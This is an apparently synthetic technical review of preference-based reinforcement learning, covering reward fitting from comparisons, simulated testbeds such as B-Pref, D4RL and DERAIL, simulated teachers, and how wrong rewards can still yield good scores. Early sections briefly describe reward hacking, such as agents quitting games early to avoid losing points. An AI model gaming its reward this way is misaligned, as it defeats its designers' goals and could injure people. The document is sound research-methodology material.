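# Simulated testbeds for learning reward functions from human preferences, and their transfer to safety-critical domains

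## Learning a reward from comparisons, and why it is tested in simulation

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine to act. A judge watches two short recordings of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A program fits a numerical score to many such choices, and the machine learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score well. The approach dates from 2011 and is best known for its part in training chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers who apply it to robots and other controlled systems mostly develop and compare their methods on simulated tasks, with a second program as the judge. These tests are quick and put nobody at risk. How far their results hold for an insulin pump, a car or an aircraft depends on what one hopes to transfer.

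### Agents, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an *agent*. At each time step, it receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. The *dynamics* are the rule, often partly random, that determines the next state from the current state and action. The agent receives a *reward* with the next state, a single number that rates the step. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

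*Hopper*, a task in Gym's widely used collection of simulated tasks, has a two-dimensional, one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot. Its state is 11 numbers that give the positions and speeds of its parts. An action is three numbers between −1 and 1 that set how hard the joints turn, and the physics simulator MuJoCo computes the resulting motion. Gym's reward formula adds a bonus for staying upright to a reward for moving forward, then subtracts a small penalty for large actions (0.001 times the sum of their squares). An episode ends early if the figure falls; otherwise it lasts 1,000 steps by default, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the current version.

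The *return* is the total reward over an episode:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,r(s_h,a_h)$$

Here τ is the whole sequence of H steps, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all sources of randomness. The reward function defines the goal, and the dynamics determine what each action leads to. Either can change without the other. For example, moving a hopper onto ice changes the dynamics but not the goal.

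Hopper's reward fits in a line of code, but few practical goals can be written so simply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where nobody knows which function of its sensor readings would express success. A rough formula can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the agent earns a high return by behaviour that its designers did not want. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) mention agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points, and warn that the same kind of flaw in a care robot could injure someone. Demonstrating the task is an alternative to writing a formula, but a person cannot easily show a one-legged machine how to hop. Preference-based methods only require people to recognise good hopping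 when they see it, which most people can do.

### The preference loop

The program records the agent's states and actions as it follows its current policy, which is usually random at first. It then cuts *segments*, short stretches of consecutive steps, from these records and selects pairs of them for a *teacher* to compare. Christiano and colleagues used segments of one to two seconds. Because answers are scarce, they also tried to pick informative pairs. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers so far, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed the teacher the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

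The teacher answers with a *preference*, saying either that one segment is better or that the two are equally good. A teacher who cannot compare them may say so, and the program discards the pair. Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent marks out of ten, although a mark would provide more information per answer.

Next the program fits the reward model, typically a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number. This fitted function is the *learned reward*, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise it. The learned reward changes with every batch of answers, so the rewards stored with the agent's past experience become outdated. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose algorithms that learn only from fresh experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) recalculates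 the rewards of all stored experience after each update, which lets the agent reuse that experience and reduces the number of questions.

The improved policy produces new behaviour, which supplies new pairs to compare, and the loop repeats. Repeating it matters because a better policy reaches states that the earlier one never visited, so the teacher has not yet judged them. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

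### From answers to a reward function

To fit a reward, the program needs an assumption about how rewards give rise to answers. Nearly all the work uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the learned reward over the steps of two segments σ¹ and σ². The model sets the probability that the teacher prefers the first at

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

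With totals of 2 and 1, the numerator is e² ≈ 7.39 and the denominator is 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11, so the probability is 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Only the gap matters, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, and they set it by convention, rescaling the learned reward to an average of zero and a constant spread. Doubling the totals to 4 and 2 raises the probability to 0.88, because a wider gap represents a stronger preference by the teacher.

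Fitting means adjusting the network until its predicted probabilities match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the *cross-entropy loss*,

$$\text{loss}=-\sum\left[\mu(1)\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu(2)\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\right]$$

where the sum runs over all compared pairs. The label μ(1) is 1 if the teacher chose the first segment and 0 if the second, μ(2) is the reverse, and both are 0.5 for a tie. In the example, a teacher who picks the first segment adds −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks the second adds 1.31. The surprising answer costs more and pushes the network harder to change. No answer rates any single step. The network has to work out from many different segments which states and actions made the difference.

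The formula also implies that teachers almost never err when the gap is large, but people sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. Kaufmann and colleagues point out a further difficulty: the reward function is fitted to predict comparisons, but the agent uses it to choose actions. A function can predict comparisons well and still yield a poor policy.

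### The 2017 experiments

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The early systems were small, and some controlled machines with four degrees of freedom using hand-coded features of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent both policy and reward. DeepMind (2017) presented the work as a safety measure, arguing that even a slightly wrong goal could lead to dangerous behaviour.

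The experiments covered eight simulated robots in MuJoCo and seven Atari video games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds per answer. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. Atari was harder, but with 5,500 human comparisons per game the agents learned a good deal on most games. On Qbert they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. Human answers were usually as useful as those of a program with access to the game's score, or somewhat less useful. On a four-legged robot, Ant, they were clearly more useful, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer an upright posture. These human results come from single runs, while the program's results are averages of three to five runs. For two of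 the robot tasks, an author supplied the human answers.

Hopper also learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. The paper estimates that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 of computing for an Atari run. Labels had become cheap enough for practical use, and the same combination of comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning was later used to train language models.

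### Why researchers test in simulation

Even with few questions, the agent needs a lot of practice. Christiano and colleagues describe hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, much of it clumsy because training starts from random movement. A physical robot would wear out or hit someone. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) adds that modern simulators run thousands of robots at once and faster than real time. It also says that only a simulator lets researchers repeat an experiment under identical conditions, which they need to compare algorithms fairly.

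The other reason is specific to reward learning. A simulated task comes with a reward written by its designer, the *true reward*, which researchers hide from the learner and use in two ways. First, a program called the *simulated teacher* adds up the true reward over each segment and uses the totals to answer the comparison at once. Second, researchers score the trained policy by the true reward it earns, often as a fraction of what an agent earns when it trains on the true reward directly. When a real person makes the comparisons, researchers can record the choices, but *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) notes that they have no access to the person's own reward function, so they cannot check the learned reward against it. For the backflip, Christiano and colleagues could only watch the result and publish videos.

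*B-Pref* turned this arrangement into a standard *testbed*, a set of simulated tasks with teachers and scores, and gave the teachers some human-like errors. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes it as the first benchmark for comparing such methods without costly human answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still relies on simulated teachers with *B-Pref*'s errors, and *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplements simulated teachers with human answers on a few simulated datasets.

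In simulation, the same reward function answers the comparisons and scores the result. A good result therefore shows that a method can recover a reward that exists and adds up step by step, as the fitted model assumes. A nurse's or a pilot's judgement may not have this form. The true reward can also include things that no observer could judge. Several of the robot tasks penalise the force in the joints, which is invisible in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty.

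### Method, reward and policy

A success in simulation can support a claim about the method, about the learned reward or about the trained policy.

A team that trains a new reward and policy on its own machine, with its own teachers, needs only the ranking of methods from simulated tests to hold. Evidence that it will hold comes from testing the same methods under other conditions. The ranking can change even between one kind of simulation and another. Christiano and colleagues found that, on simulated robots, fitting a reward to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to numerical scores, but neither was consistently better on Atari. Their procedure for choosing informative pairs also made results worse on some tasks.

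Reusing a *learned reward* is useful when the goal stays the same but the machine or algorithm changes, because engineers could then train a new policy without collecting new comparisons. A good policy from the original run is weak evidence that this will work. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and trained new agents on them from scratch. As they increased the original agent's training from 1 million steps to 8 million, with the number of comparisons unchanged, its true return rose but the new agents' returns fell. They suspect that the teacher saw almost only good running in the longer runs, so the reward model had little basis for guiding an untrained agent. HalfCheetah is a simple task, and averaging five reward models removed the failures in a small grid world,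 so the severity depends on design. Training length can also matter after a reward is corrected. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a corrected reward for a simulated glucose-monitoring task led to worse behaviour once the agent trained on it for much longer than during the correction.

Those failures occurred with the dynamics unchanged. A new environment adds another risk, because many different reward functions can produce the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in the next. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model that relied on an incidental feature of a grid world. The model produced a good policy there, but changing the layout could leave the agent with no true reward. The researchers had fitted that model directly to the true reward, which is more informative than comparisons. Lee and colleagues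 list robustness to new dynamics among the topics *B-Pref* does not explore in depth.

A *policy* transfers if the same actions still work. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in the real world. Simulators simplify friction, contact and worn parts, and a policy can get a high return because of those errors, then endanger people nearby when it runs on hardware. This can happen even if the learned reward is perfect. But a policy that behaves the same on the real machine as in simulation has a gap near zero, even if nobody wanted that behaviour.

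The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it, run that policy and score the outcome by the true reward. Kaufmann and colleagues note that in medicine or autonomous driving, one often cannot run the policy. Estimates from recorded data avoid the danger of running the policy, but they do not separate errors in the reward from errors in the policy's training, and they still require the true reward.

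## The general-purpose simulated tasks, and whether they need a reward at all

Researchers built most of the tasks in these tests for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent observes its reward, rather than to check whether an agent has learned the right reward. On some of them, an agent does well with no reward information.

### The tasks in common use

The 2017 experiments with human comparisons used Atari games and MuJoCo locomotion tasks. In an Atari game, the agent receives the screen image and chooses among joystick moves. In the MuJoCo tasks, it drives the joints of a simple body, such as Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant or the two-legged Walker2d, and earns reward mainly for moving forward. The DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) has similar bodies in the same simulator, but its reward per step lies between 0 and 1. Meta-World offers 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm at a table,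 such as pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole. Each action moves the hand in three dimensions and opens or closes the gripper.

Maze tasks test navigation. In Maze2D the agent pushes a ball to a target, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot walks to one. In Assistive Gym, a robot arm helps a simulated person, for example by feeding them. These assistive tasks have produced some of the clearest cases of reward misidentification, where a learned reward predicts comparisons well but still leads to bad behaviour.

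D4RL, released in 2020, supplies recordings of behaviour in many of these tasks, as well as in a simulated kitchen and two traffic tasks from the simulator Flow. In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from such recordings alone, and researchers run the simulator only to score the result. This suits fields where an untrained agent must not practise on the real system. The locomotion datasets are named for the agents that produced them. A "random" dataset comes from a policy that acts at random, a "medium" one from a partly trained agent and an "expert" one from a fully trained agent. "Medium-replay" data hold everything the medium agent did during training, and "medium-expert" data mix the medium and expert recordings.

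The sizes and time steps below are the defaults in the tasks' code. A *dense* reward gives graded information at every step, such as the distance to a target, while a *sparse* one is given only on success. The last column gives examples of how many comparisons researchers have used, but some tests used more.

| Task | State | Action | Steps per episode | Simulated time per step | True reward | Preferences |
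|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | screen images | up to 18 choices | varies by game | about 0.07 s | game score, frequent or rare | 5,500 |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 11 numbers | 3 numbers | up to 1,000 | 0.008 s | dense | 50–700 |
| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | 17 numbers | 6 numbers | 1,000 | 0.05 s | dense | 50–700 |
| Walker-walk (DMControl) | 24 numbers | 6 numbers | 1,000 | 0.025 s | dense | 200–2,000 |
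| Quadruped-walk (DMControl) | 78 numbers | 12 numbers | 1,000 | 0.02 s | dense | 1,000–2,000 |
| Meta-World | 39 numbers | 4 numbers | 500 | 0.0125 s | dense | 50–20,000 |
| Maze2D | 4 numbers | 2 numbers | 300–600 | 0.01 s | dense or sparse | 10–15 |

The time step determines how much behaviour a teacher sees. *B-Pref*, the 2021 testbed by Lee and colleagues, used segments of 50 steps for DMControl and 25 for Meta-World. These last 1.25 seconds in Walker-walk but only about a third of a second in Meta-World's robot arm tasks. A program that adds up rewards can easily compare two clips that short, but a person probably could not. The contractors in the 2017 experiments watched clips of one to two seconds.

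The number of preference comparisons used depends on the method and the researchers' budget as much as on the task. Lee and colleagues allowed 10,000 or 20,000 on Meta-World. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) allowed 100 for Button Press and Window Open and 4,000 for Sweep Into. Its method limits the reward gap the model can infer from a single answer and keeps the policy close to actions the agent has already tried. Averaged over the three tasks, it matched an agent trained on the true reward, while the older *PEBBLE* reached 36% of that agent's performance with the same number of comparisons.

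### B-Pref's four tasks and what they leave out

*B-Pref* uses Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk for locomotion, and Button Press and Sweep Into for manipulation. All four have dense rewards, and the agent receives positions and speeds instead of images. Lee and colleagues explain that with images the agent would also have to learn what in the picture matters, and with sparse rewards it would have to find a reward at all. A poor score could then have causes unrelated to preferences. Sparse rewards would also make the simulated teacher's comparisons less informative, because two segments that both miss the goal would each total zero, even if one came closer.

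Both suites also run every episode to a fixed length by default, so an agent gains nothing by merely staying alive or ending the episode early. Hopper's episodes do not have a fixed length, which has consequences described below.

But a robot in a home or a car on a road has cameras, people judge behaviour by what they see, and success is often all or nothing. Lee and colleagues leave images, sparse rewards, new dynamics and new starting positions to later work. A method that ranks first on the four tasks has therefore been tested only on learning from few or faulty answers when the relevant quantities are already measured and progress is visible at every step.

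Work from 2025 and 2026 still relies mainly on the same suites. Bai and colleagues used 18 tasks, including all four *B-Pref* tasks, eight D4RL datasets and four tasks from Robosuite, another robot-arm simulator. *SENIOR* (2025) used six Meta-World tasks, five of them with doors or windows, and then four tasks on a physical robot. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) used ten Meta-World tasks and the MuJoCo bodies Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. *PrefMoE* (2026) used six D4RL locomotion datasets, five Meta-World tasks and two sparse-reward AntMaze tasks, and took its labels from people.

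Other recent tests depart further from *B-Pref*. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) used three tasks in which the agent received images and saw only part of its surroundings, while a person gave feedback in real time. The agent then kept training on the learned reward without the person, for 15 minutes in a bowling game and 50 minutes in the other two tasks. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on many small decision, navigation and Meta-World tasks. The model then had to handle new tasks from the same distribution after seeing a few comparisons, without further training. The labels came from a hidden reward.

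### Replacing the reward with a constant

A simple way to check whether an offline dataset can test reward learning is to remove its rewards and see how well policies trained on it still perform. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) did this with D4RL in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They set the reward of every recorded step to zero in one version and to the dataset's average reward in another, then trained policies as usual and scored them by the true reward.

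To summarise the results, they defined a degradation percentage. Let *G* be the score after training on the true reward, *A* the score with the average reward everywhere, *Z* the score with zeros and *U* the score of a policy that acts at random. Then

$$\text{degradation}=\frac{\max\left(G-\max(A,Z,U),\,0\right)}{G-\min(A,Z,U)}\times 100\%$$

Degradation is the true reward's advantage over the best trivial alternative divided by its advantage over the worst. In Flow-merge, the agent controls vehicles where a road joins a highway. The policy trained on the true reward scored 160.3. The best alternative, a random policy, scored 117.0, and the worst scored 85.2, so the degradation is (160.3 − 117.0) / (160.3 − 85.2) = 43.3 / 75.1, or 57.7%. Both policies trained on a constant reward scored lower than the random policy.

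Shin and colleagues report these scores for one offline algorithm, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), as averages of three runs:

| Dataset | Degradation | True reward | Zero reward | Average reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 87.3% | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D-medium | 86.3% | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Flow-merge-random | 57.7% | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 |
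| HalfCheetah-random | 20.0% | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 2.5% | 4,096.0 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 0% | 467.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | −285.8 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 0% | 1,045.6 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 18.3 |
| Hopper-medium | 0% | 1,152.1 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 18.3 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 1.2% | 623.0 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 18.3 |

Maze2D and Hopper are at opposite extremes in how much they need a reward, because their recordings differ. The Maze2D recordings show a ball travelling to one random target after another, so an agent that imitates them doesn't head for any particular target. Only the reward identifies the target it should reach. In most of the Hopper recordings, a partly or fully trained agent hops forward, so imitation alone already produces hopping.

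The difference matters for comparing methods. Shin and colleagues also learned rewards from preferences, and rescaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the true reward gets 100. On Maze2D-umaze, the constant average reward scores about 13, while their best way of choosing questions reached 93.5 with 10 to 15 comparisons, so the comparisons clearly helped. On HalfCheetah-expert, the constant reward scores about 106. Five ways of choosing questions scored between 86 and 176 there, but most of this spread is probably noise. When the researchers replaced the mean of the three runs with a statistic less sensitive to outliers, one method's score fell from 125 to 66.

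They set a threshold of 20% and kept five datasets: both mazes, Flow-merge, HalfCheetah-random and Kitchen-complete, in which a robot arm moves objects such as a kettle and a microwave door. HalfCheetah-random only just met the threshold. The kitchen figures are the least reliable because the scores are tiny and reported to one decimal place. For a related dataset, Kitchen-mixed, the reported degradation of 16.7% doesn't match the formula, which gives zero because the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3.

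A low percentage may mean that the task doesn't need a reward or that the algorithm failed to use it. AWR earned 4,096 from HalfCheetah's medium recordings but only 468 from the expert ones, which show much faster running, so something other than the reward was holding it back. Shin and colleagues conclude that trivial rewards often give expert performance on expert data, but these HalfCheetah scores are weak support for that, and the results from other algorithms are better support.

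### Why a wrong reward can be enough

AWR shows the simplest mechanism. It trains the policy to copy recorded actions, but gives each action a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(\frac{R-V}{\beta}\right)$$

where *R* is the return that followed the action in the recording, *V* is the typical return from that state and β sets how strongly the difference counts. If every reward is zero, *R* and *V* are both zero and every weight is e⁰ = 1. AWR then copies all actions equally, which is plain imitation, or *behaviour cloning*. If the recordings come from an expert, the agent imitates an expert.

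A constant reward can do more than that when episodes differ in length. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1, and from the same state one recording continues for 500 steps while another ends in a fall after 50. Their returns are 500 and 50, so AWR gives more weight to the actions that kept the hopper upright. The information about the task comes from when the episode ends, since the reward is the same at every step.

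But imitation cannot explain every case. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. They used three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several Hopper datasets, agents trained on these rewards outperformed both behaviour cloning and the policy that had made the recordings. A few also outperformed agents trained on the true reward. An agent practising in the simulator with the reversed reward would probably learn to fall over quickly, since every good step would be penalised.

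Li and colleagues attribute the result to two things acting together. The first is *pessimism*. An offline agent cannot try actions missing from the recordings, so many algorithms assume that such actions turn out badly. This gives the agent an incentive to stay within the recorded data for the whole episode, which the researchers call a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it receives while staying within the recorded states and actions.

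The second is a bias in the recordings. If every way of staying within the recorded behaviour is also a good way to do the task, the reward hardly matters. In a small grid world, for example, the true reward was +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings that touched lava stopped at once, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic agent went to the key under all three wrong rewards, because only there could it continue indefinitely without leaving the data. Behaviour cloning failed because it copied common actions regardless of where they led.

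In Hopper, too, an episode ends when the hopper falls, and in the medium dataset the score is almost proportional to the episode's length. Li and colleagues also removed the steps that end in a fall before training on wrong rewards, so falling would take the agent outside the training data. HalfCheetah episodes do not end in falls, and all the recordings last 1,000 steps. Training on wrong rewards there mostly did no better than imitation would. On the medium-expert data, where recordings of equal length range from very poor to excellent, results worsened as the reward moved further from the true one.

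On Meta-World, the recordings again favoured the agent. For each task, the researchers generated 10 episodes with a scripted policy and 100 with a noisy version of it. Successful episodes included a signal that the agent had finished, while failed ones timed out after 500 steps. With wrong rewards, the two most pessimistic algorithms generally matched or outperformed behaviour cloning on goals absent from the recordings.

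The effect depends on the algorithm as well as the data. With wrong rewards on Walker2d's medium data, CQL, a popular offline method, failed almost completely, while the two algorithms proven to be pessimistic generally did well. On Hopper's medium-replay data, wrong rewards generally gave worse results than the true reward, because a varied dataset contains many ways to survive and most are mediocre, but AWR had shown no degradation on the same dataset. A degradation percentage therefore applies to a particular dataset and algorithm, and may not hold in a study that uses a different algorithm.

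The findings agree for expert data, where all five algorithms reached expert level on Walker2d and HalfCheetah despite being trained with wrong rewards. AWR's HalfCheetah scores were too weak to provide this support.

To measure the bias, Li and colleagues divide the best achievable return *J*\* by the shortfall of the worst of the three wrong rewards:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{J^*}{\max\left(J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negative}}),\,0\right)}$$

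If the best return is 100 and training on the worst wrong reward still yields 80, the bias is 100 / (100 − 80) = 5. If training on it yields 0, the bias is 1. With the paper's main algorithm, the expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d had infinite bias, meaning that training on even the worst wrong reward yielded the estimated best return.

The same effect can be useful in practice, because a pessimistic agent trained on recordings of only safe behaviour tends to remain safe even when its reward is wrong. Li and colleagues expect helpful biases in robotics and healthcare, where qualified people act or someone intervenes before a disaster. But this makes it harder to validate a learned reward on such recordings, since a policy may look sensible because of the operators' caution rather than the reward. The bias can also conflict with what a user wants, and then even the correct reward may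 fail to produce the right behaviour.

### Diagnostic tasks

Large simulated tasks also make it hard to tell why a method failed. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced very small tasks that each test one ability or one known fault. It compared methods that learn from demonstrations with an implementation of the 2017 preference method, using a simulated teacher that made no errors. Each method had 500,000 steps of practice and 15 runs per task. Scores were scaled so that 0 matches acting at random and 1 matches an expert.

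*EarlyTerm* isolates the problem of deciding when to end an episode. The agent can move between two states for up to 10 steps or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one version, so the agent should continue, and −1 in the other, so it should stop. The preference method did as well as an expert in some runs and no better than chance in others. The implementation compared only segments of equal length, which all have the same total reward within either version. The reward model therefore learned nothing from the comparisons and kept its random initial values. This is a fault of that implementation, but it shows that a teacher cannot use equal-length segments to convey whether a constant reward is positive or negative.

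*Branching* tests exploration. The agent has to choose correctly between two options ten times in a row, and a single mistake leads to a dead end. A random agent succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. Until it succeeds, the teacher sees only failures, all worth zero. The preference method did worse on *Branching* than methods that learn from demonstrations, which can copy the correct path.

In *InitShift* the order is reversed. The agent can choose between a result worth +1 and one worth −1, but the expert started elsewhere and went to a result worth +2 that the agent cannot reach, so the demonstrations are useless to the agent. Only the preference method succeeded, because it uses preferences about behaviour that the agent itself produces.

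The other tasks cover noisy observations, chance events, high-dimensional states, unfamiliar starting positions, curve-following and sorting. On several of them, the preference method's results varied greatly from run to run. Freire and colleagues suggest this happens because the learned reward determines the policy, which in turn determines which segments the teacher sees. If the agent reaches a good state that the teacher has never judged, the reward model may give it a low value by chance. Training then steers the agent away from that state, so the teacher never gets to correct the mistake.

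Of the three remedies tried, making 10% of the agent's actions random while it collected segments worked best, with results similar to or much better than the original's on every task. A bonus for states that were rare in the teacher's questions also helped on *Branching* but did poorly on the curve-following task and on a large grid, probably because the agent explored too much. Slowing the policy's training helped a little on *Branching*. A change in a walking robot's final score would hardly have separated these effects.

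*DERAIL*'s tasks are far too simple to predict how methods would rank on a robot, and the researchers did not tune the methods for them. A failure on one of these tasks is still informative, because the same difficulty may be present but not visible in larger tasks.

### Tasks built so that the reward matters

One response to the problem is to ask for behaviour that the recordings do not favour. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random episodes of CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it, and disabled the rule that ends an episode when the pole tips over. They used these recordings to train three policies, one from preferences for balancing the pole, one for swinging it clockwise and one for swinging it anticlockwise. The balancing policy kept the pole upright and in view for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings. The clockwise policy increased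 clockwise swinging from 71 steps to 128, and the anticlockwise policy increased anticlockwise swinging from 72 to 190. A constant reward could not have produced both directions from the same data, so the difference must have come from the preferences.

They did something similar in a maze without inner walls. The recordings showed only trips between random points, but the agent learned to circle the maze anticlockwise or to trace the shape of a "2" or a "Z". In another maze, 25 comparisons were enough to teach it a detour around a forbidden region. The detour is a better model of a safety requirement than running speed, since the recordings include the behaviour the supervisor wants to prevent. However, this was a demonstration in one small maze, with no count of how often the agent entered the region.

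*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collected new datasets from two familiar simulators, Meta-World and DMControl, citing the finding that wrong rewards can score well on D4RL. It used 500, 1,000 or more comparisons, and the recordings were again of the medium-replay and medium-expert kinds. Changing the tasks removes Hopper's falls, but a new dataset still needs its own test with a trivial reward. The Hopper medium-replay results suggest that varied recordings should help, though Meta-World recordings can have a helpful bias of their own.

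Taranovic and colleagues filled each dataset with equal amounts of behaviour from four policies, ranging from poor to good. Earlier work had often added random noise to an expert's actions instead, but such noise does not resemble the consistent mistakes of an unskilled operator. With 500 comparisons, their behaviour-cloning baseline succeeded in 57% of attempts on average over ten Meta-World tasks, and their method in 78%. With only 50, cloning reached 46% and their method 51% to 52%, while three of the other preference methods fell below cloning. On the peg-insertion task, cloning succeeded in 33% of attempts and their method in 23% to 24%.

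Without the behaviour cloning baseline, a success rate of 46% from 50 comparisons might have looked like evidence of a learned reward. But pessimistic algorithms can outperform that baseline even with a meaningless reward, so beating it doesn't show that the reward helped. Li and colleagues recommend training the same algorithm on both the true reward and wrong ones, and using the difference in performance to measure how much it gained from the reward.

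## Simulated teachers and real people

Early tests of reward learning mostly used a flawless simulated teacher, which always chose the segment with the higher total reward. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and wrote SimTeacher, which has five settings that imitate human weaknesses.

### How SimTeacher answers a comparison

SimTeacher receives two segments of *H* steps each and works through four steps in order.

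1. It adds up the true reward over each segment. If even the better total is below a threshold, δ_skip, it discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows the desired behaviour.
2. If the totals differ by less than another threshold, δ_equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a segment at random, with a probability that depends on the rewards.
4. With probability ε, it then reports the opposite of its pick.

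The probability in step 3 is

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)+\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\right)}$$

The *rationality constant* β sets how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the higher total. If γ = 1 and the two segments total 2 and 1, the teacher picks the better one with probability 0.52 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β approaches infinity it always picks the better one. When β and γ are both 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model that the learner fits.

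A γ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted. The last step has a weight of 1, and each earlier step's weight is γ times that of the step after it, so the teacher judges mostly by how the segment ends. (Discounting in the return shrinks later rewards instead.) Suppose one segment earns 2.2, 0 and 0 in its three steps, and the other earns 0, 0 and 2. The plain totals are 2.2 and 2, so a perfect teacher prefers the first. With γ = 0.9 the weights are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which makes the first segment worth 0.81 × 2.2 = 1.78 against 2, so this teacher prefers the second. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, and in Walker-walk they last a quarter of a second.

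The thresholds use plain totals, so a short-sighted teacher with δ_equal = 0.3 would call these two segments a tie without applying the formula, because their totals differ by only 0.2.

β and ε also produce different errors. At β = 1, a gap of 10 between the totals leads to a wrong answer about once in 22,000 comparisons, so nearly all errors fall on close pairs. ε reverses easy and hard answers equally often.

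### The six standard teachers

Lee and colleagues defined six teachers, each with at most one weakness, so that they could measure the effect of each weakness separately.

| Teacher | β | γ | ε | δ_skip | δ_equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc (noisy choice) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | adaptive | 0 |
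| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | adaptive |
| Myopic (short-sighted) | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's appendix gives ε = 0 for Mistake, presumably a misprint, since that would make it identical to Oracle.

Skip and Equal set their thresholds at 10% of the current policy's average total reward over a stretch as long as the segment, because rewards differ in scale from task to task. If a Walker agent averages 600 over 1,000 steps, it averages 30 over a 50-step stretch, so the threshold is 3. As the agent improves, Skip starts to reject behaviour that it would have judged earlier. β does not adjust to the scale of rewards, so Stoc makes more errors on tasks with small rewards.

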